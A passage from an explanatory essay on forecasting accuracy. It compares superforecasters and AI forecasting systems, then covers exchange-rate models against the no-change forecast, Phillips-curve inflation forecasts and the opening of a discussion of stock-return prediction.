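The project's aggregation methods gave more weight to people with good records and moved the average further from 50%. If several people say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%. For example, replacing an average p with p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) turns 70% into 84%. People can easily credit superforecasters for accuracy that comes from aggregation. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, initially did this but later changed its wording to credit the project's best aggregation method.

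The tournament mainly compared groups of people, so it doesn't show how far superforecasters would have beaten a base rate or a fitted time-series model. Superforecasters also don't always beat specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

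### Language models in late 2026

Language models now forecast world events better than the general public and about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. The institute extended the models' recent progress in a straight line and projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

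In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These systems can search for news and combine several models' answers. They do especially well on questions drawn from time series, where looking up a lot of past data and working out base rates helps.

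The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute must estimate how they would do on current questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human record that is no longer updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the objection is reasonable.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) scores a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, where zero is a tie. The team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging many forecasts did not make up for including weaker ones. Four of the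 ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Both people and machines struggle to beat the simple method of copying a prediction market's price. Some ForecastBench questions come from these markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters can see the price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 of the 527 entries tested had done worse than they would have by copying it. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of entries tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. The price combines many people's judgments, so even this simple method uses a great deal of information.

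Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI to have matched or beaten people on ordinary questions, and wants to test it on harder ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because too much depends on chance. The near-tie at Metaculus fits their prediction, but it could also mean that the models have only just caught up and are still improving. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* expects the answer to be clear within about two years.

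## Can economic models forecast exchange rates better than assuming no change?

A no-change forecast of an exchange rate also uses a market price, today's rate, as its prediction. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested economic theories of exchange rates out of sample and found that they did not beat this forecast. Economists in the 1970s had reason to expect better, because several theories fitted the data well within a few years of the major currencies beginning to float in March 1973.

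### What the theories said

The monetary models of the 1970s treat an exchange rate as the relative price of two countries' money. If the American money supply grows by 10% and nothing else changes, American prices should eventually rise by 10%, and so should the dollar price of a German mark. The models link prices to exchange rates through purchasing power parity, the idea that the same goods should cost the same in both countries after conversion. Higher American income strengthens the dollar, because people then want to hold more money, which keeps prices down.

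One equation covers the three models that Meese and Rogoff tested:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m*) + a₂(y − y*) + a₃(r − r*) + a₄(π − π*) + a₅TB + a₆TB* + u

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, so a higher s means a weaker dollar. The variables m and y are the logarithms of the money supply and real income, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected long-run inflation, and TB is the trade balance added up over time. A star marks the foreign country's figure, the a's are weights, and u is what the equation leaves unexplained. In all three theories a₁ is 1, so 1% more money means a 1% weaker dollar.

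The theories disagree about how interest rates affect the dollar. In Jacob Frenkel and John Bilson's model, prices adjust at once, and a higher American interest rate goes with a weaker dollar because people want to hold less money. Rudiger Dornbusch and Jeffrey Frankel assumed that prices adjust slowly, so a higher rate attracts investors and strengthens the dollar. Peter Hooper and John Morton added trade balances to this second model. Dawes's equal weights worked because forecasters knew whether each predictor should raise or lower the forecast, but these economists disagreed about which way interest rates should move it.

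### Meese and Rogoff's test

Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 for the dollar against the mark, the pound, the yen and a trade-weighted average of ten currencies. They fitted each model to the data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they moved the starting point of the forecasts forward one month at a time, refitting the models each time.

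An economist using these models to forecast an exchange rate would first have to forecast money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff instead used the actual later values. A model's forecast for November 1977 could use the values of all three from that month, while the no-change forecast used only the exchange rate from a year earlier.

The table shows the RMSE of the no-change forecast, and each model's RMSE divided by it. These figures are for a variant that uses price levels instead of money supplies, which Meese and Rogoff tried because the American demand for money had become unstable. The original versions also had higher RMSEs than the no-change forecast.

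| Dollar against | Months ahead | No-change RMSE | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.2% | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| Mark | 12 | 13.0% | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.6% | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Pound | 12 | 10.0% | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.7% | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.3% | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Ten currencies | 1 | 2.0% | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
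| Ten currencies | 12 | 8.7% | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

No ratio is below 1, so even with knowledge of the future, the theories never forecast better than assuming no change. Economists call this the Meese–Rogoff puzzle. The no-change forecast was still inaccurate, missing the yen by about 18% a year ahead.

Models without any economic theory did no better. Meese and Rogoff tried several that used only past exchange rates, and one that predicted each variable from the past values of all the variables. Extrapolating the average past monthly change was slightly more accurate than the no-change forecast for the pound at six and twelve months, but much less accurate for the yen and the ten-currency average. A weighted average of all seven main forecasts, with weights fitted by regression, never beat the no-change forecast alone.

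A few of the many variants did forecast better than assuming no change. For the yen against the mark, the Dornbusch–Frankel model had an error of 16.0% at twelve months, compared with 19.4% for no change. But with so many variants, some were likely to do better by luck, and the successes followed no consistent pattern across currencies and horizons.

#### Poor estimates or a poor theory?

In *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested whether the theories had lost only because eight years of data were too few to estimate their weights. They took the weights from earlier research on money demand and purchasing power parity, and estimated only the constant. They tried 150 combinations of values for the Frenkel–Bilson model, 330 for Dornbusch–Frankel and 660 for Hooper–Morton. For the dollar against the mark, pound and yen, no combination beat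 the no-change forecast at horizons shorter than twelve months.

This makes the exchange-rate result different from the cases where regression lost to equal weights, which were mainly due to estimation error. Here the theories were flawed, or the relationships they described kept changing. Meese and Rogoff suspected the money demand equations, which had broken down in the United States after 1974, as well as the oil shocks and poor measures of expected inflation, but they couldn't tell which mattered most. A follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), found that the models did somewhat less badly in the early 1980s.

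The theories looked better over longer periods. At 36 months, the best combinations of weights for the Dornbusch–Frankel and Hooper–Morton models had errors about 50% smaller than the no-change forecast's. But Meese and Rogoff chose these combinations after seeing the results, and the best one changed from one horizon to the next, so nobody could have known in advance which to use.

### Looking several years ahead

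In 1995 the economist Nelson Mark tested long horizons with a regression that needs no knowledge of the future:

s(t + k) − s(t) = α + β[f(t) − s(t)] + error

Here k is the number of periods ahead and f is the exchange rate that the monetary theory implies, (m − m*) − (y − y*). If β is positive, the exchange rate tends to move towards f. Mark found that the forecasts improved relative to the no-change benchmark as the horizon lengthened, up to four years.

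Twenty years of data contain only five separate four-year periods. A researcher can start a new period every quarter, but these periods overlap and mostly repeat the same information, which makes chance patterns look convincing. In 1999, Lutz Kilian reexamined the evidence with a different method of allowing for chance and found some predictability, but no more at long horizons than at short ones.

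Later researchers pooled data from several countries, much as M5's winners learned from many products at once. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, report that pooling and long horizons both increase forecasting power. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, accepts that monetary models explain part of exchange rate movements over several years, but calls the glass at best "10 percent full". The models still had no reliable advantage at horizons between one month and one year, arguably the most important range for policy.

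Some of the pooled models also looked better because researchers had compared them with a random walk with drift (a constant trend), which is easier to beat than a forecast of no change. The models performed much less well against the no-change forecast.

### Taylor rules and purchasing power parity

Central banks now mostly set interest rates instead of controlling the money supply, so economists built exchange-rate models around that behaviour. John Taylor's 1993 rule sets the interest rate at inflation plus 2 percentage points, plus half of any inflation above 2%, plus half of the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. If inflation rises from 2% to 4% and output doesn't change, the bank raises its rate by three percentage points. A Taylor-rule model subtracts one country's rule from the other's and predicts the exchange rate from the differences in inflation and output.

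Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list seven studies in which such models showed more predictive power than the random walk. Five of the seven have at least one of the three as an author. Rogoff and Vania Stavrakeva objected in 2008 that many positive results in this literature depended on the period studied or on a misreading of the tests. Some of the tests allow for estimation error, so a model can pass even when its forecasts are less accurate than assuming no change. Passing is evidence that inflation and output contain some information about the exchange rate, but a company that has to pay a bill in euros next month needs the more accurate forecast.

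Purchasing power parity has a better record, and a simple calculation shows why. When one country's goods become expensive relative to another's, about half of the gap disappears within two to four years, according to research that Rogoff cites. If that takes three years and the dollar is 20% too strong, the gap should shrink by about 0.4 percentage points in the first month, 4 in the first year and 10 over three years. The no-change forecast for the mark typically missed by 3% over a month and 13% over a year. An expected movement of 0.4 points is too small to detect among errors of that size, but a movement of 10 points might be worth forecasting.

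The forecaster can also set the speed of adjustment in advance instead of estimating it from the data. *Real exchange rate forecasting*, a European Central Bank working paper, reports that a parity model with a preset half-life can beat the random walk. The half-life is based on theory, since there are too few data to estimate it precisely. But the paper forecasts the real exchange rate, which adjusts for the price levels of both countries. A real rate can return to normal through price changes alone, without any change in the market rate, so the result is less useful to someone buying currency.

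#### What the surveys found

In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties*, Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual repeated the comparison with newer theories, including ones based on productivity and on differences in interest rates. No model consistently had a smaller squared error than the random walk, and a model that worked for one currency and period often failed for another. Some models did predict whether a currency would rise or fall better than a coin toss. A model can do this and still have larger squared errors than the random walk if it gets the direction right on many small movements but is badly wrong on a few large ones.

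Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, finds that whether exchange rates can be predicted depends on the choice of predictor, horizon, period, model and test. Taylor-rule variables and a country's net foreign assets predicted best, usually in linear models with few parameters. The no-change forecast was the hardest benchmark to beat. Traficanti (2014), summarising the survey for investors in *Exchange Rate Predictability (Digest Summary)*, says more bluntly that no model or method can forecast exchange rates consistently.

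Both readings are fair. A researcher who tries several predictors, horizons and tests will probably find a combination that beats the no-change forecast, but a forecaster has to choose one before knowing the results. The surveys are little help in making that choice.

### Could a true theory fail to forecast?

Charles Engel and Kenneth West argued in 2005 that exchange rates should behave almost like a random walk even if the monetary theory is correct.

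The argument starts from the flexible-price model. Let f stand for everything in it except interest rates. If investors expect the dollar to lose value, they demand a higher American interest rate to make up for it, so the gap in interest rates equals the expected fall in the dollar. This gives

s(t) = f(t) + λ[E s(t + 1) − s(t)]

where E means "the expected value of" and λ measures how strongly the demand for money responds to interest rates. Solving for s(t), and writing b for λ/(1 + λ), gives s(t) = (1 − b)f(t) + bE s(t + 1). But next period's rate depends on the period after it in the same way, and so on. Substituting again and again produces the present-value formula:

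s(t) = (1 − b)[f(t) + bE f(t + 1) + b²E f(t + 2) + …]

Today's exchange rate is therefore a weighted average of present and expected future fundamentals, with discount factor b. The money demand values that Meese and Rogoff took from the literature imply that b is between 0.92 and 0.98 per quarter. If b is 0.97, the current quarter's fundamentals get 3% of the weight, and those more than ten years away get about 30%.

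Suppose that f is itself easy to forecast, because each quarter's growth equals half of the previous quarter's growth plus a surprise. Investors know this, so the exchange rate already includes the growth they expect. With φ = 0.5 for the share of growth that carries over, the formula gives

change in s = [φ(1 − b)/(1 − bφ)] × last quarter's growth in f + [1/(1 − bφ)] × new surprise

The table shows how little of the exchange rate's movement remains predictable as b approaches 1.

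| Discount factor b | Effect of 1% growth in f last quarter | Effect of a 1% surprise now | Share of variation that is predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 1.0% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.33% | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.97 | 0.03% | 1.9% | 0.03% |

At 0.97, a forecaster who knows the true theory and its exact parameters would reduce the RMSE of the no-change forecast by less than 0.02%. Discovering the relationship from data would require roughly 13,000 quarters, or more than 3,000 years. Failure to beat the no-change forecast is therefore very weak evidence against a theory of this kind.

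The result applies when fundamentals wander without returning to a fixed level and the discount factor, b, is close to 1. In *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, Kano objects that in a full model of two economies, a discount factor of exactly 1 implies joint movements of exchange rates and fundamentals that don't match those observed.

Engel and West's argument has a bigger limitation: it doesn't explain Meese and Rogoff's result. In the example, the exchange rate is unpredictable only because nobody knows the next surprise. A forecaster who knew next quarter's f could work out the exchange rate exactly. Meese and Rogoff gave their models this kind of information, and the models still didn't forecast better than assuming no change.

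Rogoff concludes that the market's response to news about later years, which isn't yet visible in money or income, can't explain the models' poor fit. The equations included actual interest rates, which in the theory already reflect what investors expect to happen to the currency. He therefore attributes the poor fit to changing relationships, a mistaken equation or some other fault. Persistent errors could also have hurt the models. Meese and Rogoff allowed for these, but not very precisely, because they had less than ten years of data.

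The theory also makes the testable prediction that exchange rates should help to forecast money and income, even when money and income don't help to forecast exchange rates, because exchange rates should reflect expectations about both. Roughly as the theory predicts, a country's currency tends to rise when an announcement leads investors to expect higher interest rates there. Other influences obscure the effect within a month or so.

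### Better fit in recent decades

The old models may have failed partly because monetary policy was erratic in the 1970s. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, find that a fairly standard model fits the dollar very well in the 21st century. The model uses real interest rates, expected inflation and the American trade balance, plus measures of global risk and of the demand for safe, easily traded assets. It fitted poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s, but its fit has improved almost continuously since. Engel and Wu credit inflation targeting, which they think removed the scope for self-fulfilling expectations about the currency.

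This supports the theory, but it doesn't show that the model can forecast. The model can relate a rise in the dollar to a rise in global risk during the same month, but predicting the dollar would require knowing beforehand that risk was about to rise. Even the fit needs an out-of-sample test, because the models of the 1970s also fitted well at first, then did poorly when Meese and Rogoff tried them on new data.

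Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025), in *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, let each weight in an economic model stay constant, drift, jump or drop to zero over time. Their method favours constant weights unless there is evidence of change in the data. They report that economic models fitted this way give better predictive distributions than the random walk, even when the random walk allows for calm and turbulent periods.

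A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible exchange rate. One forecaster can beat another by estimating the chance of a large movement more accurately, even if both expect the same rate on average. That would help a bank measure its risks, but it wouldn't overturn Meese and Rogoff's result, which concerned the size of the errors in single-number forecasts.

#### Machine learning and the Canadian dollar

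The Canadian dollar should be one of the easier currencies to explain. Rogoff notes that the Canadian, Australian and New Zealand dollars move with the world prices of their countries' main exports, even in out-of-sample tests of fit. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) tries to forecast the Canadian dollar with machine learning, but its models use only past exchange rates and the time of year, so it tests model complexity rather than economic theory.

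They had 113 monthly averages up to May 2026 and kept the last 18 for testing, refitting the machine-learning models every month. The table gives the errors in Canadian cents per US dollar.

| Method | RMSE | Ratio to no change |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| Random forest | 2.02 | 1.28 |
| AdaBoost (boosted trees) | 2.25 | 1.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.28 | 1.44 |
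| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 3.08 | 1.95 |

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that linear regression beat the no-change forecast by a statistically significant margin. That can't be right, because the significance test compares average squared errors, and the regression's was about 55% larger than the no-change forecast's. The sign of the test result is probably wrong.

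Averaging the daily rates should even have helped the models. Meese and Rogoff point out that if a daily rate is a random walk, its monthly averages are not, because a rise late in one month carries over into the next month's average. This leaves a small pattern that a model could use to beat the no-change forecast. But these models had about 15 inputs and fewer than 100 months of data, so estimation error hurt their forecasts more than the pattern could help.

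#### A crowd's forecasts

People with access to the news have also forecast exchange rates less accurately than the random walk. In *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, Lehmann (2025) studied 13 Metaculus questions about whether a currency would fall past a certain level, such as 15% down against the dollar during 2022. Lehmann estimated the random walk's probabilities by simulating 10,000 paths for each currency from its current rate and past volatility, then counting how many crossed that level.

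The crowd's average squared error was 0.0725 and the random walk's was 0.0421, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The crowd generally gave higher probabilities of a large fall than the random walk did and reacted less to movements in the rate. Only the Russian rouble fell far enough, so the test favoured whichever method gave lower probabilities. Most of the 13 questions also covered the same six months of 2022, so they are much weaker evidence than 13 separate tests would be.

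## Does the Phillips curve forecast inflation better than last year's rate?

In 1958 the economist A.W. Phillips showed that over nearly a century, British wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment. This made sense, because employers who can't find workers have to offer more. Higher wages also push up prices, and governments soon used unemployment to forecast inflation. Economists later tested this theory much as Meese and Rogoff had tested theories of exchange rates, by comparing its forecasts with a forecast of no change.

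Phillips's original version didn't last. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that workers care about what their wages will buy. Once they expect higher inflation they ask for higher pay, so no level of unemployment goes with one fixed rate of inflation. In the 1970s the United States had high unemployment and high inflation together. Forecasters therefore switched to a version that predicts the change in inflation:

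inflation over the next year = inflation over the past year + b × (u* − u)

Here u is the unemployment rate and u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady, which economists call the NAIRU ("non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment"). The gap between u and u* measures slack, or unused capacity in the economy, and b is the effect of one point of slack on inflation. Some forecasters measure slack by output or by how busy factories are.

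*The Magic's Gone* (Clement 2001) reports a u* of about 6% and a b of about 0.6 for American data from 1960 to 1983. If inflation was 4% last year and unemployment is 5%, the forecast is 4.6%. If b were zero, the forecast would be last year's rate, so comparing the two forecasts shows whether including slack makes the forecast more accurate.

### Atkeson and Ohanian's test

*Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compared how well three Phillips-curve models and last year's rate forecast inflation from 1984 to 1999. The first model was the textbook equation above, the second added earlier values of unemployment and inflation, and the third replaced unemployment with an index of 85 economic indicators.

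Clement describes last year's rate as 88% more accurate than the textbook equation, which presumably means that the equation's RMSE was 1.88 times as large. The two more elaborate models came in 264 versions, with different measures of inflation and different numbers of past values. *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, a 2008 survey by Stock and Watson, reports that the ratio of their RMSE to the benchmark's ranged from 0.99 to 1.94. The best version reduced the error by only 1%, and the worst nearly doubled it. The staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, did no better than the benchmark, with a ratio of 1.01 for 1984 to 1996.

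The textbook equation seems to have failed because the relationship between unemployment and inflation changed. Estimation error can't explain much of the failure, since the equation has only two numbers to estimate. In *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?*, Lansing (2002) fitted the equation to one 15-year period after another and got values of b from 1.17 down to −0.05. A negative b would mean that a shortage of workers lowers inflation. In the late 1990s, unemployment fell to its lowest level in 30 years, so the standard models forecast more inflation than occurred. Fast productivity growth, which economists hadn't yet measured, was probably holding down costs.

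Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should give up looking for a Phillips curve that forecasts inflation. But they didn't propose last year's rate as a theory of inflation. Lansing explains that they advised policymakers to distrust an argument for changing interest rates if it depends on a particular version of the curve.

### The result depends on the decade

Stock and Watson had already found in 1999 that unemployment did not improve inflation forecasts in the later part of their data. Forecasts that used unemployment had an RMSE 11% lower than forecasts from past inflation alone for 1970 to 1983, but 1% higher for 1984 to 1996.

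*Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2007) extended the comparison to 2004. The table shows its results for forecasts one year ahead, converted to RMSEs in percentage points of inflation.

| Method | 1970–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on past inflation | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Last year's rate | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 1.77 | 0.75 |
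| Trend plus noise, refitted on the latest ten years | 1.75 | 0.60 |

The Phillips curve forecast inflation better than last year's rate did in the turbulent period, and worse in the calm one. Inflation was easier to forecast in the calm period, when every method's error fell by more than half, but it was also harder for an economist to improve on a simple rule.

Other researchers agree that the period matters but agree on little else. Lansing describes a 2002 study by Fisher, Liu and Zhou in which the Phillips curve was more accurate than last year's rate from 1977 to 1984 and less accurate from 1985 to 2000. In forecasts two years ahead, the Phillips curve was consistently more accurate. But Stock and Watson found that from 1984 to 2004, its average squared error two years ahead was about twice that of last year's rate. Fisher, Liu and Zhou also reported that a Phillips curve correctly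 predicts 60% to 70% of the time whether inflation will rise or fall, while Atkeson and Ohanian found it no better than a coin toss.

Researchers disagree partly because they have few independent tests. Fourteen years of data allow only 14 separate one-year forecasts, and Todd Clark and Michael McCracken calculated in 2006 that chance could explain much of the Phillips curve's decline.

More data and more flexible models haven't solved the problem. Stock and Watson's 2008 survey tested 192 forecasting procedures on five measures of inflation. Averages of many Phillips-curve forecasts were usually more accurate than the individual forecasts, but after 1992 they were still generally less accurate than a model that used only past inflation. The survey also covers Massimiliano Marcellino's study of 28 nonlinear models, including neural networks, for 1980 to 2004. The nonlinear models were little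 or no better than linear ones and sometimes produced wild forecasts, probably because of overfitting.

### A drifting trend plus noise

Stock and Watson's own model has no economic theory in it. It treats each quarter's inflation as the sum of a trend and temporary noise:

inflation = trend + noise

trend = last quarter's trend + shock

A jump in petrol prices that lasts for one quarter is noise, while a lasting change in how fast firms raise their prices is a shock to the trend. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so the forecaster estimates the trend and uses the estimate as the forecast. The estimate comes from simple exponential smoothing:

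new trend = old trend + K × (new inflation − old trend)

The weight K (α in the earlier smoothing formula) depends on the relative size of shocks and noise. If q is the variance of the shocks divided by the variance of the noise, then

K = [√(q² + 4q) − q] / 2

Stock and Watson's estimates imply that K was about 0.72 from 1960 to 1983 and 0.34 from 1984 to 2004. The noise was about equally large in both periods, but the shocks to the trend became much smaller.

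Suppose the estimated trend is 2% and inflation is 4%. With the earlier K, the new estimate is 2 + 0.72 × 2, or 3.4%. With the later K, it is 2.7%, because the surprise is more likely to be noise. If inflation then stays at 4% for three more quarters, the estimates reach 4.0% and 3.6%.

This explains why last year's rate was such a good forecast in the calm decades. Last year's rate gives each of the past four quarters a weight of 25%. With a K of 0.34, the model gives them 34%, 22%, 15% and 10%, and spreads the remaining 19% over earlier quarters, so the two forecasts are similar. In the 1970s the best weights were about 72%, 20%, 6% and 2%, so last year's rate gave too much weight to older quarters and lagged as inflation rose and fell.

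A forecaster who fixes K will do badly when the size of the shocks changes. Stock and Watson therefore let the variances of the shocks and the noise drift over time. Several large surprises in the same direction raise the estimated variance of the trend shocks, which raises K, so the forecast follows new figures more closely. The model still adjusts only after a few quarters of large errors. By 2004 their estimate of K had fallen to about 0.15, so the model would have reacted slowly to the start of a new surge in inflation.

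### When does slack help?

The 2008 survey found that the Phillips curve forecast inflation well in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and around 1999, but poorly around 1985 and in the mid-1990s. Phillips curves clearly beat the trend-plus-noise model when unemployment was more than about 1.5 points from the NAIRU in either direction, and lost to it when unemployment was close to the NAIRU. This is plausible because a small gap provides little information for a forecast but still adds estimation error.

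Forecasters can't use this rule as it stands, because Stock and Watson measured the gap with data from later years. *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* tested measures of slack calculated afterwards, and they seemed quite useful for predicting inflation. When the paper used only the estimates available at the time, it found the predictive ability "mostly illusory".

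Stock and Watson also suspected that most forecasters would lower their inflation forecasts, whatever the statistical studies found, if they learned that unemployment was about to jump by two percentage points. The 2008 recession soon provided a test of whether they should. According to *Variation in the Phillips Curve Relation across Business Cycles*, Phillips curves predicted a sharp and long fall in inflation, but core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, never went below zero. Bassetto, Messer and Ostrowski (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation and the Great Recession*, point out that inflation recovered in 2009–10, the only time since 1985 when the models would have predicted a fall. The gap was very large then, so the recovery is a serious problem for the rule that the curve works when the gap is large.

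A Phillips curve whose slope changes over time may forecast better. In *A State-Dependent Model for Inflation Forecasting*, Stella and Stock (2012) let trend inflation, the NAIRU and the slope all vary over time, and report better out-of-sample forecasts than models that use only past inflation. They estimate a steeper curve in the 1970s than in the 1990s, and a steeper one again after 2008. Because the model adds unemployment to a trend-plus-noise model of inflation, its success suggests that slack contains some information about future inflation, but not that an equation with fixed coefficients can use it.

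### How good policy can hide a relationship

Suppose slack does affect inflation, with b = 0.6, and inflation is at the central bank's target of 2%. The bank sees the same unemployment figures as everyone else and changes interest rates by just enough to cancel the effect it expects.

| Unemployment now | Effect of slack | Effect of the bank's response | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point below u* | +0.6 | −0.6 | 2% |
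| 1 point above u* | −0.6 | +0.6 | 2% |

An economist who runs a regression on these data will find that unemployment doesn't predict inflation at all. That is correct for forecasting, since 2% is the best prediction in both cases. But if the bank concluded that unemployment was irrelevant and stopped responding to it, inflation would be 2.6% in the first case and 1.4% in the second. Atkeson and Ohanian's result is therefore a good reason to forecast with last year's rate, but it doesn't justify a central bank ignoring the labour market.

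Gurkaynak et al. argue more generally that a model's poor forecasts needn't show that the model is wrong. They suggest asking instead whether it correctly implies which things can be forecast. Engel and West made a similar argument about exchange rates, with investors in the place of the central bank.

It is harder to show that this happened after 1984. Stock and Watson call better monetary policy the obvious explanation for the smaller trend shocks, but they didn't test it, and they warn that obvious explanations aren't always right. People could also use the argument to excuse almost any failed theory, so it needs independent support. If it is right, slack should matter more when the central bank can't respond fully. In 2009–10 the Federal Reserve had already cut its interest rate almost to zero, yet inflation rose despite the slack. This doesn't support the argument, but it doesn't refute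 it either, because the bank had other tools, such as buying bonds.

A moving NAIRU (u*) could also hide the relationship. Hall and Kudlyak show that if the true u* tends to rise and fall with actual unemployment, a Phillips curve fitted with a constant u* will look almost flat. For example, unemployment of 8% indicates little slack if u* has risen to 7.5%.

### Where judgment wins

Professional forecasters have predicted inflation better than most models. In *Forecasting Inflation*, Faust and Wright (2013) compared many methods and found that surveys of forecasters beat the models, often by a wide margin. Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei reached the same conclusion in *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?*, and found that adding model forecasts to the surveys hardly helped. They suggest that professionals may notice a structural break before it shows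 up in a regression.

Much of this advantage comes from two numbers in the survey, its estimate for the current quarter and its long-run forecast. Faust and Wright drew a smooth path between them, which was about as accurate as the full survey. For example, if forecasters think inflation is 4% now and will settle at 2%, a straight path over four quarters gives 3.5%, 3%, 2.5% and 2%.

Forecasters have an advantage over a model that uses only past quarters when they estimate current-quarter inflation, because they can see daily petrol prices and the first monthly price figures before the quarter ends. For the long run, they can look to the central bank's target. Like the doctors who rated biopsy slides, they supply good inputs, which a crude formula can combine into a forecast.

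Christopher Sims found that the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts beat last year's rate over 1979 to 1995 as a whole, but not from 1984 onwards. Their advantage came from the years when inflation was changing quickly.

### The surge of 2021 to 2023

Inflation changed quickly again in 2021, and this time most experts didn't predict it. Storm shows in *The art of paradigm maintenance* that the Federal Reserve's policymakers didn't foresee the surge and then kept projecting a quick return to 2%.

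The simple rules also failed to predict it. The table applies three of them to the official US consumer price index, measured from December to December. The Phillips-curve column is only a rough illustration, because it uses the old values of 0.6 for b and 6% for u*, with unemployment from the previous December.

| Year | Actual inflation | Last year's rate | Old Phillips curve | Always 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
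| 2021 | 7.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2022 | 6.5% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| 2023 | 3.4% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| RMSE (points) | | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The Phillips curve did worst in 2021, when it forecast lower inflation because unemployment was still 6.7% after the pandemic lockdowns. It also did worse than last year's rate in each of the next three years, when it forecast rising inflation because unemployment was low, but inflation fell. Lowering u* to 4.5%, a more modern value, leaves its RMSE at 4.0.

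The better of the other two rules changed from year to year. In 2022 the previous year's rate was off by only half a point, while a forecast that inflation would return to 2% was off by 4.5 points. In 2023 the 2% forecast was much closer. Setting K in the trend-plus-noise model involves the same choice. Starting from a trend of 2%, four quarters of 7% inflation raise the estimate to about 4.4% if K is 0.15, and to almost 7% if K is 0.72. The higher K would have worked better in 2022, but the lower one would have been better in 2023.

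Some economists did predict the surge from theory. In the Mercatus Center's *Joe Gagnon on 25 Years of Excess Unemployment and the Phillips Curve*, the economist Joe Gagnon recalls applying "standard textbook macro" to the huge government spending packages that followed COVID-19 and expecting inflation. Gagnon still finds it hard to believe that almost no professional forecasters did the same. The reasoning resembles a Phillips curve, but it starts from the demand that the spending would create rather than from current unemployment, so economists using it could foresee a rise that neither past inflation nor current slack could show.

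One correct forecast is weak evidence, especially when the forecaster describes it afterwards. Gagnon also admits he expected some upward pressure on inflation in 2019. None came, because the economy could sustain a lower unemployment rate than it had seemed to.

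## Does anything predict stock returns better than their past average?

Unlike inflation, which tends to stay near last year's rate, one year's stock return is almost no guide to the next, so the benchmark forecast is the average return over all past years. Economists usually forecast the equity premium, the return on the stock market minus the interest on safe short-term government debt. For large American companies, it averaged about 4.9% a year from 1872 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.8%, so a premium anywhere between −13% and 23% was ordinary.

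People have used dividends to forecast returns since at least 1920. The dividend yield is a year's dividends divided by the share price. If dividends grow at a constant rate forever, then

return = dividend yield + dividend growth

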